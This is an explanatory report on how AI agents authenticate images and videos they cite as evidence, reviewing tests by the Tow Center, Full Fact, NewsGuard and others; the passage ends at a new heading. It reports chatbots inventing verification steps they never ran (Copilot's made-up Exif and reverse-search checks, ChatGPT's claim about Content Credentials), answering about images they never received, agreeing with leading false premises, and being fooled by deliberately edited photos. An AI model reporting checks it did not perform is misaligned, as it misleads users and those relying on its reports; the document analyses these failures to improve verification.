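# Authentication standards for images and videos that AI agents cite as evidence

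## What it takes for an image or video to count as evidence

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as web search, to carry out a task. When asked what happened at a protest or after an explosion, it may return a photograph or video with its answer. The agent is citing that item as evidence if it presents it as support for a factual claim. Sometimes the item is only an illustration, like a stock photo of a courtroom above a story about a trial. To authenticate an item is to show, to a stated standard of proof, that it is what its presenter takes it to be. Courts, archives and human rights investigators have long done this, but an agent has to do it quickly and usually has only a copy of a copy to examine.

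A picture that spread online in October 2026 shows protesters at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, throwing fireworks and waving Palestinian flags. People shared it as a scene from that month's protests in France. Students had in fact been demonstrating since late September against poor classroom conditions and underfunding, and a national day of action on 17 October led to several violent incidents, but the scene at the tower did not happen. Full Fact's *France protests* (2026), a round-up by the British fact-checking charity, reports that the file contains a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal indicating that someone made or edited the picture with OpenAI's tools.

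Suppose a user asks an agent whether the protests turned violent, and the agent answers yes and attaches this picture. The answer is right and the evidence for it is worthless. (A reader who later learns that the picture is fake may well conclude that the violence was fake too.) To avoid this, the agent would have had to settle four questions, which people tend to run together when they ask whether a picture is "real":

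1. Is the file unaltered? An item has integrity if it is complete and nobody has changed it in any respect that matters.
2. Who made it, when and where? These facts single the item out, and together they are its identity. The maker may be a person with a camera or a person with an image generator.
3. Does it show what the caption says?
4. Does what it shows support the claim?

The Eiffel Tower picture could pass the first question, about tampering, if the file is unchanged since the OpenAI tool produced it. It fails on identity once someone presents it as a photograph, and its caption is also false.

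The same round-up covers footage from 2023 that people passed off as new. An agent could confirm that such a clip is unedited, that a camera filmed it and that the street is in France, and still date it three years too late. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes an explosion clip that people shared as proof of Ukrainian military losses. Someone made the clip with AI, and it had been circulating since 2025, so it could not show any later event even if a camera had filmed it.

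Failures on the fourth question are harder to see, because nothing is wrong with the picture. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2026), a study of misleading image posts on the social network X, describes a post announcing a ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all Apple and Google devices. The attached image was a news report that the two companies' app stores had blocked DeepSeek in Italy and some other countries, which contradicts the claim of a total ban. A video can fail in the same way. A genuine clip of a car burning in Paris on 17 October would show that a car burned, but not who lit it or whether the march as a whole was violent.

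An item can also technically fail the first question but pass the rest, as when a newsroom blurs a bystander's face or a platform compresses a video on upload. Whether such a change matters depends on the claim. An image with a blurred face can still support the claim that a crowd gathered, but not that the person whose face is blurred was there. A failure on the fourth question is the one an agent can often fix by itself, by narrowing the claim to what the image or video supports.

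### How much of the false material is AI-generated

Much of the technical research addresses only one part of the second question. *MIC* (2026), a paper on AI-generated misinformation, notes that most work on detecting AI-generated images tests whether a machine made the picture, not whether the content fits the claim beside it. Going by the numbers, AI-generated images appear to be a minority of the problem, though a growing one.

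In October 2026, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), also from Full Fact, counted four published checks with suspected AI involvement in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. More than three quarters of the charity's work still concerns falsehoods produced without AI. These are not all miscaptioned photographs, since Full Fact also checks politicians' statements and other text, and it chooses what to check. But misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to an account of a Full Fact report in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

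For images and videos alone there is a better count. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected about 152,000 pairs of posts and notes from Community Notes, the system through which X users attach corrections to misleading posts. They sorted the pairs into three categories:

| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned (authentic media in a misleading context) | 60.2% | 75.6% |
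| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

An agent with a flawless detector of AI-generated media, and no other check, would have let through about five in six of these images and seven in eight of the videos. These figures are approximate because the researchers used keywords and an AI model to assign the categories. When they checked 600 cases by hand, they agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category. The notes run from January 2021 to January 2026, so the pooled share understates how common AI-generated media had become by the end of that period.

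AI-generated images and videos are also overrepresented among the posts that get the most engagement. Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the top 1% of posts each month by reposts, likes and replies. On average, the AI-generated share of image posts in that group was 1.56 times the share among all image posts. For videos, the ratio was 1.25. If a search tool favours material that has spread widely, an agent will encounter synthetic media more often than you would expect from the table.

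"Miscaptioned" in this count covers failures of both the third and fourth questions. Borenstein and colleagues separate the two. They gathered 26,979 image posts, also from Community Notes, and used an AI model to label how each one misleads. The most common label was "slanted", which covered over 7,000 posts whose images give a biased or exaggerated impression of the truth. Images attached to the wrong event, person, place or time were less common. The researchers checked labels by hand and judged 79.3% of them correct, but under 60% for one variety of slant, so the ranking is provisional. It also depends on the collection, since mismatched images ranked first among cases from professional fact-checkers. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) likewise describes images out of context as the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle.

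That paper also reviews evidence that people find a false claim more credible with an image than without one, and that a written rebuttal makes the claim less credible but does not remove the credibility the image added. An agent that gives a wrong answer therefore probably does more damage if it also attaches the wrong picture.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. It classed 94 of them as substantively misleading and 46 as having substantive potential for specific harms, such as unrest or financial loss. The sample is not presented as exhaustive.

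### What an agent has in hand

The best file to examine is the original, with its full resolution, every frame, the sound and the data that the device recorded. Agents rarely see it, because platforms usually re-encode uploaded videos. Re-encoding compresses the picture, often shrinks it, and commonly strips out the data about the device. A person watching sees much the same scene, but the compression blurs the fine noise that some forensic tests depend on.

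A thumbnail is a small still image, sometimes cropped, in which street signs, badges and number plates become unreadable. A video's thumbnail is one frame out of thousands, so it doesn't show what happened before or after. A screenshot is a new file, so any date and device data it contains describe when and on what device the screenshot was taken. It may preserve an account name and a posting date beside the image, but anyone can forge both.

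Often the agent has no picture at all, only the text around it. This is an awkward position, because the caption is the very thing in need of a check. Another page's description of the picture is at one further remove, and the agent inherits whatever that writer got wrong. (It can still be the best evidence available, if the writer is a fact-checker who had a better copy.)

An agent can open a web page and receive only the words. Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes the tool that the company's Claude 4.6 models use to open web pages. The tool returns text and PDF documents and rejects other types of content. An agent that opens a news page this way reads the text but does not see the photograph on it. The text may also come from a stored copy that is older than the live page.

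A model does not receive everything in an image file. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to image input, says that Claude receives no image metadata and only the first frame of an animation. The system also shrinks large images before they reach Claude. A 3840 by 2160 pixel picture becomes 2576 by 1449 for recent models, under half of the original pixels, and 1456 by 819 for older ones, about a seventh. The guide warns developers not to rely on Claude to detect fake or synthetic images, because it cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. OpenAI's documentation likewise says that its models do not process file names or metadata and may receive a resized image. GPT-6 Astra takes most images at full size by default, but the "low" setting shrinks a 3840 by 2160 picture to 512 by 288 pixels, less than 2% of the original.

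These limits apply to what the model receives through its image input. An agent can recover much more if a developer also gives it code that reads a downloaded file directly. So the same model may be able to run a check in one product but not in another, and "I checked the image" could refer to very different checks.

According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a citation records the page's address, its title and the citation's position in the AI's answer. It doesn't identify a particular picture on the page, so a reader can't tell from the citation whether the publisher has since replaced the picture.

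### Tools and records for checking a copy

Metadata is information about a file that is stored inside it, such as the capture time, the camera model and sometimes the coordinates. Photographs commonly carry it in a format called Exif. It bears directly on identity, but *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that anyone can easily edit metadata that isn't protected by a digital signature. A capture date in unsigned metadata is therefore a lead to follow up. A missing date means little, because platforms often remove metadata.

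A hash is a short value that software computes from a file. In practice, it changes if any part of the file changes, so two files with the same hash are the same file. An agent that records the hash when it retrieves a file can later show exactly which file it cited. The hash doesn't show what happened to the file before then, and a different hash is not a sign of fraud, since ordinary compression changes it.

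Reverse image search takes a picture as the query and returns copies of it or pictures that resemble it. *Image search*, part of the documentation for the Chinese model family Qwen, describes this tool for agents alongside one that finds images matching a written description. A text search for "fireworks protest Eiffel Tower" returns pictures that fit the story, including any that someone made to fit it. A reverse search can find the same footage on a page from 2023, which proves that it doesn't show an event from October 2026. If a reverse search finds nothing, the footage may be new, or the index may not include the earlier copy.

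Provenance is the origin and history of an item, including any edits. An agent can reconstruct it from metadata, earlier copies and witnesses, or read it from a signed record in the file, such as a Content Credential. But as Young and colleagues write, "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". How much to trust the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item, when they held it, and what they did to it. Most media on the web has no such record from before its first upload. An agent can at least start one when it retrieves a file, by saving the file and recording its URL, retrieval time and hash.

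### Two ways to be wrong

An agent can accept a false item or reject a genuine one, and precautions against the first error tend to make the second more likely. An agent that refused every video without a complete history would never accept a fake, but it would also reject most real recordings of police violence or war crimes, which tend to come from bystanders' phones through social media. Courts decide in advance how much proof is enough for a given purpose, and an agent needs to do the same.

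Deliberate deception can produce either error. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic and synthetic media look authentic. The watermark in the Eiffel Tower picture suggests how the first kind might work, since it indicates that someone made *or edited* an image with OpenAI's tools. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could use such a tool to change a patch of sky and circulate the result. A hasty checker would find the watermark and conclude that the whole scene was fake.

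People can often discredit a genuine recording without any attack, by calling it fake. The advantage they gain from this because fakes are common is called the liar's dividend. For example, a politician caught on tape can say that AI made the tape, and this excuse becomes more plausible as the public sees more fakes. Denials of a genuine image's authenticity were rare among the posts that Borenstein and colleagues studied, numbering fewer than 800 even when combined with two other minor categories. This is weak evidence that the tactic is unusual, because the collection contains only posts with an image, and someone who wants to disown a recording has little reason to post it.

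An agent adds to the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get when people doubt real recordings, whenever it reports "I could not confirm this" as "this is fake". A failed search for confirmation does not show that a recording is fake. That claim needs evidence of its own, such as an earlier copy or a trace of the tool that made the recording.

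## The Tow Center's 2025 test of seven chatbots on ten news photographs

In mid-2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven AI chatbots ten news photographs and asked whether each was real, and for its location, date and source. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that 14 of the 280 answers (5%) succeeded, meaning they gave the right location, date and photographer.

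The seven chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, running o4-mini-high and GPT-5. The photographs came from photojournalists at prominent agencies and showed events that often attract misinformation, such as floods, earthquakes, protests and war. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by running a reverse image search and following the links.

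GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct. If the Tow Center divided the queries evenly, each model received 40, and GPT-5 produced about 11 of the 14 fully correct answers. Perplexity's Pro Search mode got one of ten photographs right. Overall, the chatbots identified the location correctly more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. Chatbots that got the location wrong often got the rest wrong too.

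The 5% figure excludes some answers that would still have been usable, because a user asking whether Valencia flooded in October 2024 needs a photograph's place and date more than the photographer's name. But the test was easier than the work an agent often has to do. Reputable outlets had published every picture, usually with a credit, whereas an agent often has to deal with a clip that a stranger uploaded an hour ago. All ten photographs were also genuine, so the test could show whether chatbots reject real pictures but not whether they accept fake ones.

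Ten photographs are also too few to rank the chatbots with much confidence, so the individual failures are more informative than the scores. The photographs weren't a random sample of news pictures, but even if they had been, one success in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Asking several times about the same ten pictures doesn't help much, because a picture that is hard once will probably be hard again.

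### Searching by description and searching by pixels

A reverse image search engine computes a fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns, and looks for similar fingerprints in its database. Unlike a hash, this fingerprint is meant to survive shrinking and compression, so the engine can match a small copy to a large one. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words, and refined the search as they went. GPT-5 was a partial exception, since it sometimes returned pages that contained the exact image.

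One of the ten photographs shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024, and an ordinary reverse image search finds news articles that credit it to him. This photograph was Perplexity's one success, though it took a longer route. It identified the flood and the date from a Spanish-format number plate, stonework typical of southern Europe and muddy brown water familiar from coverage of the disaster. It then searched for photographers who had covered the flood until it found Saiz.

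Grok's deep research mode identified many of the same clues, but it also read the words "Venice Beach" on somebody's shirt. It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, then concluded that the photo showed a flood in Venice because everything else in it looked European. A human checker would have given the shirt almost no weight, because people wear shirts from places they have never been to.

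Searching by description can also fail when the description is accurate. Given a photograph of a house in Azgour, Morocco, wrecked by the September 2023 earthquake, the deep research mode of o4-mini-high identified it as a kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine, damaged by shelling. CJR points out that "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Such a description identifies only a type of scene. To establish which scene the camera recorded, an agent needs a copy of the same picture or details that only one place and time could supply.

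Anyone who wants to mislead an agent can exploit its reliance on clues. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes an experiment with another picture of the Spanish floods. The testers used an AI tool to add a street sign in Arabic, put some people in military clothing and remove the words "Guardia Civil" from a rescuer's jacket. Gemini confidently placed the scene in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake and did not detect the editing.

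The wording of a question can also mislead a chatbot. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when asked neutrally. When the testers wrote that they had read it was from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and invented supporting detail. An agent runs the same risk if it builds its search query from an image's caption. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent which summarises a misleading video into search terms may end up searching for the misinformation.

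Many of the chatbots found the exact spot of a Los Angeles protest by reading blurred signs in the photograph. Such clues are most useful when no copy of the picture exists online. Bellingcat, an investigative group, tested how well chatbots use them in 2025 with its staff's own holiday photographs. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), gives the results of the second round, in which 24 models tried to locate 20 photographs for up to 10 points each. Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the winner two months earlier, although it had done better than that model in the Tow Center's test. The order probably reversed because GPT-5's occasional reverse image searches help only with published pictures. Most of the models invented something at some point, and even the best sometimes confidently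 named the wrong place.

### A report of checks that never took place

Copilot's answer about one photograph is worse than a wrong location. The picture showed the aftermath of an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot said that it had:

- extracted the Exif metadata
- run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex
- used a Bellingcat tool that estimates location from shadows
- corroborated the photo credit in the records of the US Copyright Office.

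It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

The metadata check could not have happened as described, because the testers had uploaded a screenshot without that data. CJR treats the rest of the report, including its tools, coordinates and sources, as invented too. A real search on three engines would very probably have found a published copy of the picture, and no published copy would have pointed to Moscow.

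A reader can sometimes catch a wrong answer by looking at the picture, especially when the answer involves a landmark as recognizable as Saint Basil's. But a reader has almost no way to catch an invented check, and a list of several methods that agree would persuade a careful person to stop looking. If the conclusion had been more plausible, the report would have been more dangerous than a bare guess.

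An agent that says "I ran a reverse image search" is making a factual claim and needs evidence for it. That evidence is usually available because the software around a model can log each tool call and its result. The agent should therefore report a check only if it appears in the log, and should give the result recorded there. If a check failed to run, or the agent had no tool for it, the answer should say that the check was not done.

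Testers at WITNESS encountered a milder version of the problem when they asked Gemini to run a reverse video search on an AI-generated clip of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shoplifting. Gemini couldn't find the clip or anything like it, but produced irrelevant information anyway.

### When a missing match is evidence

Every model in the Tow Center's test called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabeled six. Sometimes a chatbot called a downloaded copy of a photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the other way round. Chatbots were still making such errors in March 2026, when the Guardian reported that Gemini and Grok were misidentifying a photograph of the graves of schoolgirls killed in a bombing in Iran as fake.

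GPT-5 wrongly labeled a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated. Its explanation was that "a thorough reverse search" had not found the picture with news outlets or photo agencies, including Reuters, and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real.

The argument "if this were genuine, I would have found it, and I didn't" is reasonable when a search is likely to find a genuine picture, but that is less likely than GPT-5 assumed. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) got reverse search results for only about 70% of a set of news photographs, although publishers had already run all of them. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) reports that reverse image search returned no web pages for 172 of 624 news images from fact-checking articles, or 28%.

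Suppose an agent handles 100 press photographs, of which 90 are genuine and ten are new fakes that match nothing. If the search finds 70% of the genuine ones, it returns no match for the other 27 or for the ten fakes. An unmatched picture therefore has a 27% chance of being fake (10 of 37), up from 10% before the search. That is a reason to look further, but not nearly enough to call the picture AI-generated.

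When a reverse image search finds no match for a new picture from a bystander, the result doesn't provide even that much evidence. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of media-based misinformation, notes that AI-generated images have no earlier version for a search to find. The search will also miss practically all genuine new pictures, because nobody has published them before. Finding no match therefore doesn't change the chance that the picture is fake.

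The choice of search engine also matters. Hunter (2026), in *No Exact Matches Found*, searched for a photograph taken in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens found no exact matches and returned a message that the picture might be unique or not yet widely shared. Google's AI Mode misidentified the location. Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites. An agent that used only Google Lens could have run a real search, made the same argument that GPT-5 made about Gaza, and still been wrong.

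A missing match is stronger evidence when a particular archive should contain the picture and the agent can search it properly. Suppose a caption credits a photograph to a named Reuters photographer on a given day. If the agent searches Reuters' own archive and finds that photographer's other pictures from the day but not this one, the credit is probably false. A false credit would not show that AI made the picture or that the event did not happen. In most cases, the agent can say only which engines it searched and when, and that it found no earlier copy.

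### Longer searches and newer models

Several of the chatbots had a "deep research" or "extended thinking" mode, which spends longer on a question. In the Tow Center's test, these modes produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. Without them, the models more often declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. For an agent that cites evidence, a confident error is worse than a refusal because it misinforms the user. The Venice and Kharkiv answers both came from deep research modes. More time doesn't fix a search that started from the wrong clue, since each later step builds on the mistake.

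All of these models are now old, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones. The most similar tests measure somewhat different things.

Other tests have examined whether chatbots can recognise fakes, which the Tow Center's test could not show because all ten of its photographs were genuine. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), of the ratings company NewsGuard, reported in January that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini failed to identify 78% to 95% of unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. Ahmed (2026) reports that most chatbots the Brennan Center tested between February and October could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves. Full Fact (2026) also received false answers when it asked chatbots about viral fakes.

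Other tests have given better results on finding out where a picture comes from. *MMSearch-Plus* (2025) is a set of questions that an agent can answer only by identifying a picture and then researching it. In one item, the agent sees a concert and must find out what time the singer performed. It has to work out the artist and the festival from lyrics, signs and a stage prop, then find the official schedule. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on these questions. It scored 28% without tools and 54% with tools that included image search, text search, a zoom function and a text reader. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, rose from 11% to 26% with the tools, which nearly matched Astra's score without them.

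Their system deals directly with the Morocco problem by storing every image under a label that the model can pass to a tool. The model can then crop a detail and send the crop itself to image search, whereas many of the 2025 chatbots could send only a description. Zhou and colleagues added all the tools at once, so the gain is not due to image search alone. At 54% accuracy, the system still gets nearly half of the questions wrong.

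Yu and colleagues ran a test closer to a fact-checker's work, though with videos. They made 222 misleading videos, keeping only those that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recognize as misleading by watching them. Nine models then had to search the web for the original footage and explain what was false. The best, GPT-5.5, fully explained 43% of the videos. It identified 88% of the false points when editors had spliced real footage to suggest a false time, place or attribution, but between 11% and 17% when the changes were AI-made, such as a swapped face or an inserted scene. Every video was misleading, so these figures don't measure how often the models would wrongly call a genuine video misleading. The models' recurring errors included focusing on an irrelevant detail, as Grok had done with the shirt, and ending the search before they had enough evidence to explain the whole video.

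## Full Fact's 2026 record of chatbots vouching for false images

The Tow Center tested chatbots on genuine photographs. Fact-checkers mostly handle false claims, and in February 2026 Full Fact began testing chatbots on the claims it was checking. Just before publishing a fact check, a reporter asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim, like one a reader might ask. The charity asked again after publication. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors.

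Full Fact's list has 39 entries, but the charity doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. One entry can also cover errors by several chatbots. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This ranking is fair only if every chatbot got every question, which Full Fact doesn't state.

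For posts in general, there is at least a rough rate. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts on X. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. By that measure Grok did about as well as a human colleague. Either images and videos are much harder for it than ordinary claims, or Full Fact's list comes from a large number of questions that Grok mostly got right. (Both could be true.)

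### The errors by type

| When | Error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fact check | Accepted a fabricated or edited item as real | 14 | An AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window |
| Before | Accepted a scene from a game or TV series as real footage | 2 | A clip from an Egyptian series, taken for footage of an Israeli soldier |
| Before | Gave genuine media a false place, date or event | 10 | A Corpus Christi procession in Poland, described as a protest in Southampton |
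| Before | Called genuine footage AI-generated | 1 | A 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates |
| Before | Made a false statement about text alone | 6 | A denial that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales |
| After the fact check | Repeated an error about an image or video | 5 | A fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, still called real |
| After | Made a new error, about text alone | 1 | A statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York |

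Of the 39 entries, 32 concern an image or video. Several of the fakes depicted real events. Someone set fire to Jewish charity ambulances in Golders Green, London, in March, and a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on the Ryanair flight. A chatbot that searches for such an event will find plenty of accurate reports, but they don't show that a particular picture is a photograph of it. This may explain some of the 14 errors, though the list doesn't include the chatbots' reasoning.

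Chatbots that misplaced genuine footage sometimes disagreed about where it came from. Grok said a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro said it showed the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023. NPR (2025) found a similar problem with pictures supposedly from the war between Israel and Iran. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from that conflict, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Evidence that a caption is false rarely supports any particular replacement, so an agent should report that the caption is wrong and leave the location open until it has found the true one.

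Four of the five models misidentified a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 as the march of the same name in May 2026. Most of the caption would have been right, so an agent that checked only the slogan would have found nothing wrong. To detect the error, it would have needed an earlier copy of the video or a detail that differed between the two marches.

Only one entry involves genuine footage that a chatbot called AI-generated, whereas every chatbot in the Tow Center's test made that mistake at least once. This is probably because Full Fact asked about claims it was already checking, which would seldom include genuine pictures with true captions. Even the footage of the market fire in the Emirates had a false caption, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was right to reject the claim but gave the wrong reason. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how often chatbots reject pictures they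 should accept.

The table has no row for invented source details because they accompany other errors, and most of the list gives only the verdicts. In one case, ChatGPT matched a clip of a fire in Glasgow to a named Israeli outlet, an exact date and a street in Tel Aviv. Such details can also spoil a correct answer, as in one of the textual errors. Asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. But it then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact debunks.

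### The companies' objections

Google told Full Fact that the trial used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that most people don't use. Full Fact had accessed all the chatbots through their APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. Two of the three Gemini models it tested were from the older 2.5 generation.

The list allows a partial test of Google's objection. Removing both Gemini 2.5 models eliminates three text entries from before publication, but all 27 entries on images and videos remain because another model also got each of them wrong. Removing every Gemini model leaves 24 of those 27. The objection therefore weakens conclusions about Gemini but does little to weaken the finding that chatbots vouch for false images.

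Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, accepted only one of the 14 fabricated or edited items as real, a picture of Earth seen from a moon crater, while Grok accepted 13. But the Gemini model also gave a false place, date or event for four of the ten genuine items. The counts are small, and it's unclear whether 3.1 Pro was in the trial from the start, but recognising a fake and identifying a real scene are different tasks, and a newer model won't necessarily improve at both.

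Google also said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them, to adapt its wording slightly. It ran this retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then Full Fact's own articles were available for Gemini to find, so the retest can't show what the website would have told a user before publication, when the user had no fact check to read. (There is also some history between the two. Google used to supply more than a third of the charity's funding and has withdrawn it, as Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*, reports. Anyone who suspects a grudge can check the individual errors, most of which name the model and the item.)

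OpenAI likewise objected that the API is not the typical ChatGPT experience. Its more serious objection was that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A chatbot that follows a link may receive only the page's text, or nothing. This appears to have happened in one entry. Given a link to an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT "the East Lancs car boot sale". Both answers seem very unlikely from a model that had received the image.

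OpenAI's objection undermines the trial as a measure of how well models recognise fakes by looking at them. It is less of a defence of the answers, because a chatbot that couldn't open the picture should have said so. The objection suggests that some of the errors came from chatbots describing pictures they hadn't seen, which a better vision model wouldn't fix.

Grok's errors account for 20 of the 27 entries, even without any of Google's or OpenAI's models. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment.

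### When the chatbot has the file

NewsGuard's January 2026 test avoids the problem with links because its analysts uploaded the videos themselves. Chomnalez and Marchl used Sora to make 20 videos that advanced false claims. The analysts used a free online tool to remove the small moving logo that Sora stamps on its videos. They then asked each chatbot two questions about each video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", or 40 prompts per chatbot.

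| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% |

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, although "I can't tell" is often the best answer an agent can give. Refusals probably account for only a small part of the failures, because the chatbots gave a disclaimer that they couldn't detect AI-generated content in only 2.5% to 13% of the tests. ChatGPT gave this disclaimer least often, although an OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that it "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". Because all 20 videos were fake, a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly.

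The logo made a large difference, and the chatbots mostly cited it as their evidence, so they were largely reading a label. Grok misread the logo on one video, about a supposed transfer of fighter jets from Pakistan to Iran, and described the video as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

Some labels are also invisible, so a chatbot needs a tool to read them. Sora files can carry a Content Credential, which is a signed provenance record. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a case in which ChatGPT was given a Sora video that contained one and confidently answered that it could find no Content Credentials. If ChatGPT had no means of reading them, it was again reporting a check it had not made. That answer would be particularly misleading, because a user could take the supposed absence of credentials as a sign that a camera had filmed the scene.

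In November 2025, AFP reported on a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker whom prosecutors had charged in a corruption case, in Portugal. His whereabouts were unknown, and people trying to find him asked Google's AI Mode about the picture, which it wrongly identified as authentic. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, traced the picture to a web developer in the Philippines, who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. More than a million people had viewed it. AFP also found that Gemini and Copilot had identified a Gemini-generated picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as real.

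Yet in NewsGuard's test two months later, Gemini correctly identified all five pictures that the analysts had made with Nano Banana Pro, even after they removed the visible watermark. Google attributes this to the Gemini app's ability to check for SynthID, the invisible watermark. Recognition depends on the generator leaving a mark and the model having a tool that reads it, not on the same company having made both. AI Mode evidently either lacked such a tool or didn't use it.

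Chatbots still disagreed about fakes in autumn 2026. On 24 September, Donald Trump hosted a state dinner for Xi Jinping at the White House. The next morning, a fake picture spread of Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger at the dinner, as he really had done at another dinner in 2025. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked Grok whether the picture was real. Grok said yes, and when he asked again, it gave the same answer because "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event".

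The picture matched the event because someone had made it by altering a genuine Getty photograph of the dinner. An altered photograph will usually match the event in every respect except the alteration, so a match is almost worthless as evidence that a picture is intact. Comparing the picture with the original, which was on Getty's website, settles the matter. ChatGPT and Gemini both called the picture fake, and Gemini pointed to a fork and spoon that seemed to have fused. Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence either way, which is less useful than the right answer but much better than the checks it had invented for the Tow Center. Novak tried only one picture on the four chatbots, so the exercise shows that the failure still happens but can't show how often.

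### Genuine photographs and the people who shared them

Two incidents from 2025 show how a chatbot's wrong answer can harm people who shared something true. On 9 June, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of service members sleeping on a floor after Trump had sent the National Guard to Los Angeles. The San Francisco Chronicle had published them the same day. A user replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT wrongly identified the pictures as soldiers at Kabul airport during the 2021 evacuation. Grok made the same mistake, and other users accused Newsom of passing off old photographs as new.

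The ChatGPT analysis was convincing because it was specific. It gave a title for the set of photographs, cited metadata dated 19 August 2021, and named DVIDS, a US military media archive, as the place of first publication on 22 August. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, searched DVIDS for those dates and found no match, which was good evidence against the analysis because ChatGPT had named that archive as the source. Reverse image searches also found no copy from before 9 June. The person who posted the screenshot later ran a reverse image search, found the Chronicle's article and withdrew the claim.

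Omar al-Qattaa photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, emaciated and in her mother's arms, for AFP in Gaza City on 2 August. When users asked Grok about the photograph that month, it identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. People then accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Mistral's chatbot Le Chat also placed the photograph in Yemen, although AFP's articles are part of its training data.

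Both sets of photographs resemble an earlier, much-photographed event, and both chatbots gave the details of that earlier event in very confident language. A chatbot can therefore create the liar's dividend even if nobody set out to discredit Newsom or Caron, because it was enough for someone to ask an honest question and post the answer.

### After a correction appears

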